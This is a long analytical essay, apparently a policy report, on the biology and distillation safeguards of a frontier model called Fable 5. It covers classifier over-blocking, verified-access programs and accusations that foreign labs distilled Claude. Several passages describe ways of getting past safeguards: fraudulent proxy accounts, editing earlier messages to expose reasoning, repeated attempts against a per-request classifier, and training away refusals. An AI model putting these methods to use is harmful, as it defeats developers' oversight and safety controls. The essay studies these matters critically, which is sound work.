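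Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* dates the new classifier's release to 6 August for the Claude apps and its developer platform. Customers who use Fable through Amazon, Google or Microsoft were to get it later. A hospital whose software ran on one of those services could therefore have faced the old blocking for longer than a patient using the app.

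The revision mostly helps people with everyday questions. Fable will now usually interpret laboratory results, discuss symptoms or explain biology for a class, and it gives doctors and nurses more help with clinical tasks. Requests about dual-use research, such as virology and drug design, still go to Opus 5, and Anthropic said in August that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research and drug development.

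Anthropic has described the 85 percent reduction in two ways. The August announcement applied the figure to biology-related fallbacks in general. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reported that the safeguards fired 85 percent less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine, and that research and development in the life sciences would still go to Opus. Both statements can be true if elementary questions caused nearly all the fallbacks at launch. If researchers still trigger fallbacks as often as before, their requests made up at most 15 percent of the original fallbacks. A virologist is therefore unlikely to see an 85 percent improvement, and may see none.

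A more serious gap is that Anthropic did not give a detection rate for either version of the classifier. It says it verified that the new one would "still generally trigger" for harmful content and dual-use research. Outsiders therefore know roughly how much the revision reduced the burden on users, but not whether or how much it weakened protection.

Later releases have kept the restrictions on research biology. Fable 5.1 came with the same ones as Fable 5. When Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 in November, it said that it can offer the model to everyone because of strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity.

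Before the August revision, Anthropic replaced Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 as the model that answers blocked biology questions in Fable's place. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* reports that the newer model did better on all of the company's life sciences tests. It scored 10.2 percentage points higher on a set of organic chemistry tasks and 7.7 points higher on protein-related tasks. A user whose harmless question is blocked therefore loses less than in June.

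But a better fallback also gives more help to a malicious user whose request the classifier has caught. Anthropic says Opus 5 still has important limitations on long, autonomous research tasks, where it expects the most substantial biological risks. This makes the fallback more defensible for a single question than for a long project, and it means Anthropic has to reassess the fallback with each new Opus model. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5, for example, scored 82.6 percent without safeguards on a protein design test, above Mythos 5.1's 79.1 percent. Anthropic still sends flagged biology requests to the older Opus 5.

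### An illustrative calculation

A simple calculation with invented figures shows when broad blocking is justified. Suppose people hold one million biology sessions with a model, and ten are malicious. The classifier catches 95 percent of the malicious sessions, or 9.5 on average. A broad version also blocks half of the harmless sessions, about 500,000. A narrow version blocks 85 percent fewer harmless sessions, about 75,000.

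Suppose also that each false positive costs the user $5 in time and quality, and that a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The broad version then costs users $2.5 million and the narrow one $375,000. The benefit depends on the chance that an unstopped malicious session would lead to a catastrophe. If that chance is one in a million, catching 9.5 sessions avoids an expected loss of 9.5 × 0.000001 × $1 trillion, or $9.5 million.

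| Chance of catastrophe per malicious session | Expected loss avoided | Net benefit, broad version | Net benefit, narrow version |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 1 million | $9.5 million | $7.0 million | $9.1 million |
| One in 10 million | $950,000 | −$1.55 million | $575,000 |
| One in 100 million | $95,000 | −$2.4 million | −$280,000 |

The broad version is worthwhile if the chance is above about one in 3.8 million, and the narrow one if it is above about one in 25 million. Nobody can estimate such a chance to within a factor of ten, so one careful person could put it at one in a million and another at one in ten million, and they would disagree about the broad version without either making a mistake.

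The narrow version does better in every row only because the example assumes that detection stays at 95 percent. Narrowing the classifier saves users about $2.1 million. At one in a million, each additional malicious session that gets through adds $1 million to the expected loss, so detection could fall to about 74 percent before the added loss cancelled the saving. At one in 100,000, it could fall only to about 93 percent. Anthropic has not published its detection rates, which therefore matter most to people who think the model is very dangerous.

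The flat cost of $5 per false positive is also unrealistic. Someone who asks about a blood test loses little when Opus 5 answers, and the August revision mainly removed blocks of that kind. Many of the remaining blocks affect researchers, who may lose hours. If each of the 75,000 remaining false positives cost $50, the narrow version would cost $3.75 million and no longer be worth it at one in ten million.

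The example also treats every malicious session as a separate attempt, but a determined group can try again. If each request had a 95 percent chance of being caught, a group that made 14 independent attempts would have a better than even chance of getting at least one through. One answer is far from enough to build a weapon, and the company may notice an account with a series of flagged requests. Protection therefore depends on both the classifier's accuracy on each request and the company's ability to detect repeated attempts.

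Even the narrow version stops about 7,900 harmless sessions for every malicious one. Malicious users are so rare in the example that any realistic classifier would stop far more harmless sessions than malicious ones. A flag alone is therefore very weak evidence that a user is malicious.

### Why the average hides the burden on biologists

The overall rate of fallbacks, which Anthropic put at under 5 percent of sessions at launch, could be that low even if the classifier blocked every biology session. If 3 percent of all sessions concerned biology, blocking all of them would add only three percentage points to the rate. The rate also counts a session with one fallback the same as a session in which the user got nothing done. And it can fall because biologists find Fable useless and switch to another model, which removes their sessions from the count.

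Independent tests show the same pattern. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a 2026 article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that the testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 twice, once including fallback answers from Opus 4.8 and once counting every refusal as a failure. Counting refusals as failures barely changed the overall score, which fell from 75.14 to 74.92 percent. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.18 to 55.56 percent, which moved Fable from second place to 94th. Vals AI also found that Fable refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity.

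Fable refused and Opus 4.8 then correctly answered more than a third of the GPQA questions, which accounts for the gap between the two scores. In Anthropic's favor, the fallback made up for almost all of the refusals on exam questions. A user of the Claude app would have lost little, but a company using the API without a fallback would have received no answer to those questions.

Exam questions are a poor substitute for research, however. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* compares the two current models on a benchmark of scientific research tasks, where Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 percent and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6. Anthropic attributes the difference to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. The 0.7-point gap is again an average over many tasks, so the gap on some of them may be much larger. Anthropic gives a score for Mythos 5.2 but none for Fable 5.2 on protein design, which is much closer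 to the work that the safeguards restrict.

### The overbreadth criticism

Critics say the safeguards block far more than the danger justifies, and their most familiar complaints concern basic questions. The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'* reports that the blocking became a running joke, and that even after the August revision one observer quipped that Fable still wouldn't explain how babies are made. Users also reported that some sessions stopped mid-task because of harmless requests, which matters more with a model that people use for jobs lasting hours.

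Anthropic never really disputed that its safeguards blocked harmless questions. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had joined the company the month before, calling the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Dianne Na Penn, who leads product management for Anthropic's research and labs, told Goldman that the company expected to block some harmless requests at first and wanted to make the model available as soon as it safely could. The critics were right that the questions were harmless. Dual use doesn't justify blocking a school lesson on reproduction, and the only justification was that accepting such blocks allowed Anthropic to release the model earlier.

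Organizations that test AI models also complained. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8 percent of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's index, mostly on science questions. Evaluators reported that it refused about 35 percent of the tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. The pass rate was 22.8 percent on tasks Fable 5 handled alone, but only 17.6 percent on those Opus 4.8 took over. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, recorded the switch in a separate log, which evaluators had to search to find out which model they had tested. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic required users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days, and the foundation did not want to expose its private questions.

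Anthropic has since met some of these objections. It published benchmark results for Fable 5.1 with the safeguards on and explained which model had answered when they intervened. It also allowed eligible customers to use Fable 5.1 without having their data retained. Testing with the safeguards on is reasonable, because the public can't use the model without them. The Batch's article makes this point too, but adds that the scores can go out of date whenever Anthropic adjusts the classifiers.

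Besides affecting rankings, the classifier makes it harder for outsiders to find out whether it is needed. Part of the case for it is that Fable can give help that people could not get elsewhere, and to check this, outsiders would need to test the model's biology with the classifier off. Anthropic gives some outside evaluators versions of its models with fewer protections, but the company chooses who they are. The best remedy would be for Anthropic to let more independent testers measure both the model's abilities and the classifier's errors, which it could do without opening the model to the public.

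Some users object to paying for requests the model did not answer. Anthropic charges for refusals that come before any output in three categories: biology, distillation and frontier LLM development. It does so partly to make attacks on the safeguards more expensive, and partly because false positives were rarest in these categories as of September 2026.

Both reasons have limits. At Fable 5.2's price of $8 per million input tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads), a blocked request of 10,000 tokens would cost about 8 cents. Making 100,000 such attempts would cost about $8,000, which might deter an amateur but not a state. The low false-positive rate presumably refers to requests outside the classifier's intended scope. A toxicologist's harmless question is inside that scope, so Anthropic can count the block as correct and still charge for it. The charge is small for most people,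 but it falls on the users whom the safeguard serves worst. Refunding users with a record of legitimate work would remove much of the unfairness while still charging attackers.

Working biologists have the strongest complaint. Those who pay for Fable are buying the same underlying model as Mythos, but the classifier sends their protein and drug design work to Opus 5. Anthropic reported at launch that its protein design experts had used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design by around ten times, and that nine of 14 protein targets had yielded strong candidates. In Anthropic's results for Mythos 5.1, nearly half of the proteins the model designed for 12 targets bound to their targets in laboratory tests, compared with a typical 10 to 15 percent in the field.

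Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, mocked the company for turning away people who use AI to study cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Goldman reports the remark as part of the backlash against limits on AI development, so it concerns more than the biology classifier. A scientist who trains models on biological data could run into both the classifier and those limits. Neyshabur also argued that concentrating such capabilities in a few hands slows science and does humanity more harm than good.

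Anthropic replies that it wants biologists to have these capabilities, that Opus 5 can help them in the meantime, and that vetted scientists can apply for Mythos. Broad restrictions can also be defended without relying on the company's good intentions. Almost every security measure inconveniences far more honest people than attackers, because honest people are far more numerous. Airport screening, for example, searches a great many innocent travelers for every hijacker it catches. The number of biologists affected therefore doesn't show by itself that the restriction is too broad. That also depends on how much each of them loses and what the restriction prevents. Delaying access to dangerous abilities can also be valuable if governments and laboratories use the time to prepare.

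This defense is convincing when a restriction is short or does little harm to the people it affects. The fallback limits the harm to someone who asks an occasional question. But laboratories that work on virology or drug design every day have faced the restriction since June, and the gap between Opus 5 and the best model grows with each new version of Mythos. The benefit of the extra time is also hard to measure, while the lost research is a real harm even if nobody can quantify it.

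More retraining is unlikely to help these scientists much. The August revision worked because the classifier had been misclassifying elementary questions as dual-use research, which better rules and examples could correct. When a virologist asks about virology, that classification is correct, so only information about the person asking could justify a different answer.

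## Verified access as a narrower alternative

Verified access relaxes some safeguards for people who pass a check, which can cover their identity, employer, project and workplace security. The general block still applies to everyone else. The need for verified access predates Fable 5. Interviews for *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026*, a review by the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, suggested that model safeguards often restricted beneficial work in biology.

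The case for a general block rests on the assumption that no narrower measure would be enough. If a developer could admit most legitimate biologists at little extra risk, keeping them out would prevent a lot of research and add little safety. But a working verification program makes the general block easier to defend, because the people it hurts most can still get access. Both points depend on how many scientists can get access through the program.

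Vetting can be added to the invented example of the narrow classifier, which blocked 75,000 harmless sessions and caught 9.5 malicious ones. Suppose each blocked session costs a researcher $50, and vetting admits 80 percent of the researchers but also one in ten of the malicious users. Vetting then restores 60,000 sessions, worth $3 million, and lets through about one more malicious session (0.95 on average). If a catastrophe again costs $1 trillion and each malicious session has a one-in-a-million chance of causing one, vetting adds $950,000 to the expected loss and is worthwhile. If the chance is one in 100,000, it adds $9.5 million, which exceeds the benefit. The break-even point is about one in 317,000. Attackers who can pass a background check are probably more capable than average, so the chance of catastrophe could be higher for the sessions that vetting lets through.

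### Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program

Anthropic's program is for life sciences professionals whose work the general safeguards obstruct. Organizations can register through a form, *Claude Mythos access*. Anthropic notifies those that may be eligible and then vets them. The announcement of Mythos 5.1 mentions the vetting but does not list the criteria.

In June, Anthropic planned to remove the biology and chemistry safeguards for participants and leave the cybersecurity ones in place. By September it had a more cautious plan, which was to give participants Mythos 5.1 with a separate set of biology safeguards designed for professional research and development and keep all other safeguards. Anthropic now describes these biology safeguards as "more permissive for biology-related work" and offers them on Opus and Sonnet models as well as Mythos. A verified pharmacologist could therefore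 get help with drug design from Mythos 5.2 instead of Opus 5, but might still be blocked on the most dangerous topics. The remaining restrictions also limit what a malicious participant could get.

Anthropic says it developed the program and enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government. In September, the company offered Mythos 5.1 only to US organizations and was coordinating with the government to add others, including international partners. The export control order in June had given the company an obvious reason to seek the government's agreement before admitting foreign users.

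It is hard to tell how much the program has reduced the burden on biologists. Anthropic's announcements in August and September refer to "our first participants", and its page for Mythos 5.2 refers to "a set of vetted organizations", but none of them gives a number.

### From promise to availability

When Fable 5 launched on 9 June, Anthropic said that some biomedical researchers and companies would be able to join a biology program "in the coming weeks". In July it invited applications for research grants on rare diseases. According to Clinical Research News' *Anthropic Announces Rare Disease Research Claude Grants* (2026), grantees could spend their credits on Opus or other generally available models approved for biology, so even they did not get access to Mythos through the grant.

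In August, Anthropic published protein designs it had made with Mythos and Opus models in *Claude accelerates protein design*. There, the company acknowledged that its most capable model still blocked life science research and called an access program one of its highest priorities. On 27 August, it offered scientists around the world 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions, but said researchers in biology and chemistry "will still be limited to our Opus-class models". It also announced that it had enrolled the first participants in the verification program, 11 weeks after the launch.

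Enrollment was by invitation at first, as R&D World reported in early September. By December, Anthropic was inviting life scientists to apply for Mythos 5.2.

The shutdown in June lasted less than three weeks, so it directly explains only part of the delay, although negotiations with the government may explain more. Anthropic moved faster in cybersecurity. Its partners in Project Glasswing got Mythos 5 on the first day, and in October Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three levels of access, so that security teams could apply for the one that suited their work. More caution in biology is reasonable because society cannot repair the damage from a pandemic as it can patch software. But for most of the summer, biologists who objected to the general block had only a promise of access, which made the block harder to justify than it would have been with a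 working program.

### Data retention as a cost of access

Mythos 5.2 costs the same per input token as Fable 5.2, but participants may give up some confidentiality. At the June launch, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of all traffic on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and future models of similar or greater capability, including traffic through other companies' cloud services. Business customers who had arranged for Anthropic to keep none of their data could not apply that arrangement to these models.

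Anthropic said it stores traffic for two reasons: to detect new kinds of attack, especially those spread over many requests, and to find false positives. It promised not to train models on the data, to log every time a person looked at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. The first reason is especially strong for verified users, because a developer that relaxes the classifier checking each request has to rely more on noticing suspicious patterns across requests. But a drug company's requests may contain unpatented molecules or confidential patient data.

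In September Anthropic announced an alternative called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The customer stores the data in its own cloud infrastructure, automated monitoring runs there, and by default the customer's own staff do any human review. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from the fall and let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 without retention in the meantime. For Mythos 5.2, according to the product page, that interim exception is available only to cybersecurity customers who already had it. The page lists no exception for life scientists, who by default accept 30-day retention until the new system reaches them.

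The new system protects trade secrets better, but it relies on the customer to investigate its own people. An employer may well be the best judge of whether an employee's requests fit their job, but it can't be trusted to investigate if the whole institution is hiding something, as Biopreparat was.

### OpenAI's arrangements

OpenAI runs several programs for life scientists, and its most detailed public terms are in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, an application form for organizations that want to use its mainline models for biology. Applicants must prove their identity, their affiliation and their authority to apply, and must have a research purpose that fits their institution's mission. The contract allows only the activities described in the approved application. OpenAI also asks organizations to confirm that they have channels for reporting misconduct, controls against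 insiders such as periodic access reviews, and a named person who oversees use of the program. Organizations must report any suspected misuse or unauthorized access within 24 hours.

OpenAI also has a specialized model, GPT-Rosalind. In a test with Dyno Therapeutics, the best of its ten submissions ranked above the 95th percentile of human experts at predicting the function of RNA sequences. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) sets three conditions for access: research with a clear public benefit, good governance and safety oversight, and secure control over who uses the model. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes another program, which gives institutions with suitable biosafety and security controls fuller answers on dual-use topics. OpenAI concedes there that its standard safeguards "can create high friction" for some beneficial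 research.

| Program | What users get | Who can apply | What limits remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Life Sciences Verification Program | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet with relaxed biology safeguards | Life sciences professionals (Mythos 5.1 went only to US organizations at first) | Biology safeguards for professional use, and all other safeguards |
| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Biology Research | Mainline models for biology | Organizations with a verifiable research purpose | Only the uses in the approved application |
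| OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind | A specialized life sciences model | US enterprises from April 2026, eligible organizations worldwide from September | Only approved users in secure environments |
| OpenAI, Special Access Program | Fuller answers on dual-use topics | Selected institutions with service agreements | A block on help with weaponization and other acute risks |

OpenAI thus had a program for vetted life scientists about two months before Fable 5 launched, and opened it worldwide while Mythos 5.1 was still limited to US organizations. This shows that a developer can run such a program at some scale, but not that the vetting works, since an applicant who deceived the company might go unnoticed. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) also reports that more than 100 scientists have called for tighter controls on the sensitive biological data used to train AI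 models. These controls would limit what a model learns instead of who can use it.

### The precedent of DNA synthesis

Companies that make DNA to order have faced a similar problem for years. Many compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and, if they find a match, check whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Most customers order nothing worrying and face little scrutiny. The United States now has a national policy on this screening, and CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* advises research organizations to prepare before the policy's procurement deadlines.

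In the AI programs, the developer vets an organization once, in advance, and then relaxes the safeguards on many later requests. This suits a conversation, since a scientist can't wait days for approval of each question. But the developer must decide before it knows what the user will ask, whereas a DNA supplier knows exactly which sequence it would be shipping and where. OpenAI's approved-use rule partly makes up for this by tying access to a described project. A developer could also ask a verified user for a new explanation, but only when their requests move well outside that project.

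### Insiders and stolen accounts

Vetting can confirm that someone is a scientist, but the users in all five biological cases that Anthropic disrupted were scientists. An affiliation check might have approved some of them. A covert access service like the one behind the blocked grant application could also try to buy or steal verified accounts.

Security controls can reduce these risks. Accounts tied to approved staff in a managed environment are harder to share, and access reviews can reveal accounts still in use after their owners have left. Verified users also have to act under their real names, and their whole organization may lose access if they misuse the model. This should deter a lone insider more than a state, which can set up a respectable institution and supply convincing paperwork.

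Verified access is therefore weakest against the well-resourced actors whom Anthropic cites as a reason for the broad biology block. This is a good reason to keep blocking the most dangerous requests even from verified users, as OpenAI does, but a weaker reason to exclude, for example, an established cancer laboratory whose project has nothing to do with pathogens.

### Who gets left out

A large drug company can easily name someone to monitor insider threats, but a startup with three employees may have nobody to spare. OpenAI's terms also require most customers to cover third-party claims that arise if anyone uses their access in violation of the terms, which is a bigger risk for a small laboratory. An independent scientist has no institution to confirm their affiliation, and students depend on a supervisor who is willing to apply. Foreign scientists had to wait longer for both companies'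 most specialized biology offerings. If the best models speed up research as much as the developers say, these differences could widen the lead of rich institutions.

OpenAI's list of approved uses includes scientific education under an institution's supervision. OpenAI also pays the access costs of selected developers who work on diagnostics, vaccines and early warning systems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model*. For its discounted subscription for scientists, Anthropic verifies the head of an academic or nonprofit laboratory, who can then add other researchers. Anthropic could use the same method to bring students into the verification program, although it would need stronger checks than it uses for the discount.

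Developers could also match the checks to the risk. Biology could have several levels of access, as cybersecurity already does, with light checks for routine protein design and strict ones for work on dangerous viruses. Developers could rely partly on institutional biosafety committees, which already review research with biological hazards. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), a draft policy from the main US funder of biomedical research, would strengthen these committees and extend their rules to cover all biohazards. That would help small universities more than independent scientists, who often have no committee.

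### Who decides

Verified access gives a private company power over which scientists can use the best tools. OpenAI's terms let it suspend access at its sole discretion and without a refund. Anthropic also has a conflict of interest, because it now does its own drug discovery. Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) describes programs for rare childhood muscular dystrophies and partnerships with six organizations, including Bristol Myers Squibb. An applicant to Anthropic's verification program could therefore compete with the company or one of its partners.

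Government involvement can check a company's self-interest, but officials could favor domestic firms or exclude scientists for reasons unrelated to safety. Some critics worry more about too little government involvement. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that Anthropic blocked the five cases voluntarily and that no law required such guardrails. Without such a law, a company can also drop its guardrails.

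The developers can fairly reply that a general block is also private control, and a harsher kind, because it shuts out every biologist, while vetting restores access for some. But a general block treats competitors alike, whereas vetting requires a judgment about each applicant and so leaves more room for favoritism. Published criteria, deadlines for decisions, written reasons for refusals and an appeal to someone outside the company would make favoritism harder without weakening the checks.

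## Distillation of restricted models by foreign laboratories

Classifiers and vetting apply only to the model the developer runs. A laboratory that copies the model's abilities into its own model can offer them to anyone, with whatever safeguards it chooses. Anthropic's distillation safeguard is meant to prevent such copying.

### How distillation works

The developer of the weaker model, called the student, sends a large set of tasks, such as programming problems, to the stronger model, called the teacher, and saves the answers. If possible, the developer also saves the reasoning traces, the working that the teacher writes before it answers. A trace shows the student how to find a bug and check the repair, which a correct program alone does not.

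The developer then discards bad examples and trains the student on the rest. For a task x and a teacher's answer with tokens y₁ to yₙ, training adjusts the student's parameters to reduce the sum of −log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) over all tokens. This sum is large when the student assigns a low probability to what the teacher wrote next. With enough examples, the student tends to write what the teacher would have written, even on new tasks.

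The teacher model can also grade the student model's work. The student attempts a task several times, the teacher scores each attempt against a list of criteria, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. This can be harder to recognize as copying because the teacher may need to output only a number.

Distillation is often legitimate. Google, for example, distills its large Gemini models into the cheaper Gemini Flash models, according to *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) by Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to be on OpenAI's board. Academics also distill commercial models, and the field largely accepts this if the results don't compete with the originals.

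A single request from a distiller can look like ordinary paid use. Anthropic's example is a prompt that asks for expert data analysis with complete reasoning. Many customers might write such a prompt, but Anthropic saw variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. A classifier that evaluates each request separately would miss this pattern.

Distillation differs from stealing the model. According to Toner, a thief would need to copy a file of probably several terabytes, and would then have all the model's abilities without paying to train it. A distiller gets only training data and still needs its own model, chips and engineers.

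### The accusations

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September, Anthropic named seven laboratories, including the original three.

| Laboratory | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
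| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not accused | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count given |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No count given |

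Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the laboratories used proxy services that resell access. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with unrelated requests.

Anthropic said it attributed each of the February campaigns with high confidence, based on internet addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. The timing of MiniMax's campaign fitted the company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

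Other US developers have made similar accusations. In a memo to a House committee on 12 February, OpenAI said that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions (The News). Google's threat researchers found attempts to extract Gemini's abilities and said such attacks had increased over the previous year (Just Security). On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

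The laboratories have said little in public. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters about OpenAI's memo. Alibaba had not replied to the state-run Global Times about Anthropic's accusation when the newspaper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who said that distillation is common across the industry and that Anthropic wanted to "kick away the ladder". Less than three months later, Anthropic accused SenseTime as well.

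In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba had held nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). The September figure for an overlapping period is five times as large, perhaps because the traffic grew or because Anthropic later traced more of it to Alibaba. Not every exchange adds new training data. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up outputs it had already extracted.

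Some of the traffic came from the laboratories' own customers. Anthropic says that Moonshot passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days and presented the answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. Moonshot also saved at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek did much the same. Such requests contained working passwords and police surveillance data, so the practice harmed people uninvolved in the competition between laboratories.

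### Whether copying is cheap

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) argues that distillation gives Chinese laboratories capabilities close to those of the best models at a fraction of the cost. How much the distillation data costs and how much capability it transfers are separate questions.

The data is probably cheap. When Fable 5 launched, Opus models cost about $25 per million output tokens. If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens, an invented but plausible figure, the output from MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would have cost about $650,000, and the output from Alibaba's 151 million about $7.6 million. The large inputs in long programming sessions would raise these totals, while shared subscriptions and stolen payment cards would lower them. By comparison, Toner puts the cost of training a leading model at tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

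It is harder to say how much capability the data transfers. Anthropic reports that in its own research, distillation produced significant gains in programming, reasoning and the use of software tools with fewer exchanges than the laboratories had collected, but it gives no figures. The laboratories also rebuild their networks after every ban, which suggests that they find the data useful.

Even the White House, which has condemned distillation, said in an April 2026 memo that the copies don't reproduce the full performance of the original models, as Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* reports. According to ASIS International, the memo also said that the copies can seem comparable on select benchmarks at much lower cost. The evidence therefore supports the claim that distillation transfers useful abilities cheaply, but not that it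 transfers a whole frontier model.

### How much of China's progress it explains

The strongest claim comes from a September advisory by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which accuses six companies of running such campaigns and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. The agencies infer this from the campaigns' scale and sophistication, which is weak support because a company can spend heavily on something useful that isn't central to its strategy.

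The advisory's dates are also inconsistent. Its list of US models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3 includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after mid-2025. DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025. Some of the data may have gone into later versions, but the stated period would still be wrong.

Toner thinks distillation is unlikely to be the only or even the main reason Chinese developers can follow US companies so quickly. She considers several other factors at least as important and regards Chinese researchers as innovative. Anthropic also credits the laboratories' talent and their access to US chips through smuggling and foreign data centers.

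Nobody has published a measurement that settles how central distillation is to any particular laboratory. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which favors sanctions, concedes that the public record doesn't show this. The best test would be to train the same model with and without the distilled data, but only the laboratories could do this exactly. Outsiders could run a smaller version of the test on an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download.

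Even a good estimate of past benefits would overstate what blocking could achieve, since a laboratory that loses access to one teacher model can use another. The advisory's list for Moonshot includes OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which account bans cannot stop anyone from distilling because its weights are openly available.

### Whether copies lose their safeguards

Anthropic said in February that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards, and in September that the safeguards "do not transfer". Classifiers certainly do not transfer, because the distilled model never receives them.

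A student model can learn the refusals that a developer trained into the original model if its training data contains them. But a laboratory that wants programming skill has little reason to collect refusals and will probably discard any it gets. The student then learns the skill without the refusals, unless the laboratory adds its own. Laboratories can choose which behavior to teach. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude write alternatives to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics.

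Anthropic also cites a US government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with malicious requests far more often than US models. The test shows that the model's safeguards were weak, but not that distillation weakened them. A laboratory that spends little on safety would release a poorly protected model even if it had collected all its own data. Distillation worsens the problem mainly by making such a model more capable.

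How much distillation increases the risk of weapons uplift depends on whether general skill carries over into dangerous subjects. Anthropic reports that a distilled model can help people gain dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about either subject, because better reasoning helps with almost everything. If this is right, a biology classifier can't fully prevent distillation from spreading biological capability, and the case for a separate distillation safeguard is much stronger. Anthropic has not published these experiments in enough detail for others to judge the size of the effect.

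### Objections to the accusations

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, argues in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that Anthropic's claims are not transparent enough to be fully believable. Anthropic holds the account records, chooses what to release and benefits if the government acts against its competitors. It has some reason for secrecy, because detailed evidence would help distillers avoid detection. The similar reports from OpenAI, Google and the US agencies make it unlikely that Anthropic invented the campaigns, but they give much less support to its exact counts. An independent auditor could check those counts without publishing the detection methods.

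Others see hypocrisy in Anthropic's complaint. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) points out that in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading about 500,000 books from pirate libraries. The comparison weakens Anthropic's commercial argument that others unfairly profit from its work, but not its safety argument, because it has no bearing on whether a copied model is dangerous.

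Lambert also has little sympathy for developers if the Chinese laboratories pay for outputs and use the service as intended, even if the terms forbid it. This is a reasonable view of an open purchase, since companies study competitors' products all the time. But Anthropic describes false identities, stolen payment cards and stolen access keys, which are wrong whatever the buyer does with the answers. The hardest cases fall between these two, such as SenseTime's purchase of transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, which it could make without opening a fraudulent account itself. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) singles out such purchases as especially hard to stop.

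### What the safeguard does

When Fable 5 launched, requests flagged by the distillation classifier went to Opus 4.8. This offered limited protection because Opus models were the main targets. In June, Zhipu spent ten days extracting reasoning directly from Opus 4.8 through 273 fraudulent accounts. Now no model answers attempts to extract reasoning.

Anthropic has added other defenses. Claude gives users a summary of its reasoning, which is less useful for training than the full trace. Since Fable 5.1, new API accounts cannot change the instructions or messages that come before Claude's reasoning, because distillers used such changes to expose that reasoning. Anthropic also looks for signs that accounts belong to the same network and can require proof of identity from accounts that seem to resell access or operate from unsupported countries.

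Most people will notice little effect from measures against distillation, because these produce comparatively few false positives. They mainly burden developers whose software edits earlier parts of a conversation, researchers who want to study a model's full reasoning, and academics whose distillation the field would accept. Toner warns that many of these measures are also likely to flag legitimate customers.

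The US agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. This measure is more troubling because a customer wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers without knowing it. Anthropic's first safeguard on frontier LLM development had the same flaw. A visible block is fairer, although a distiller then knows that the developer has noticed.

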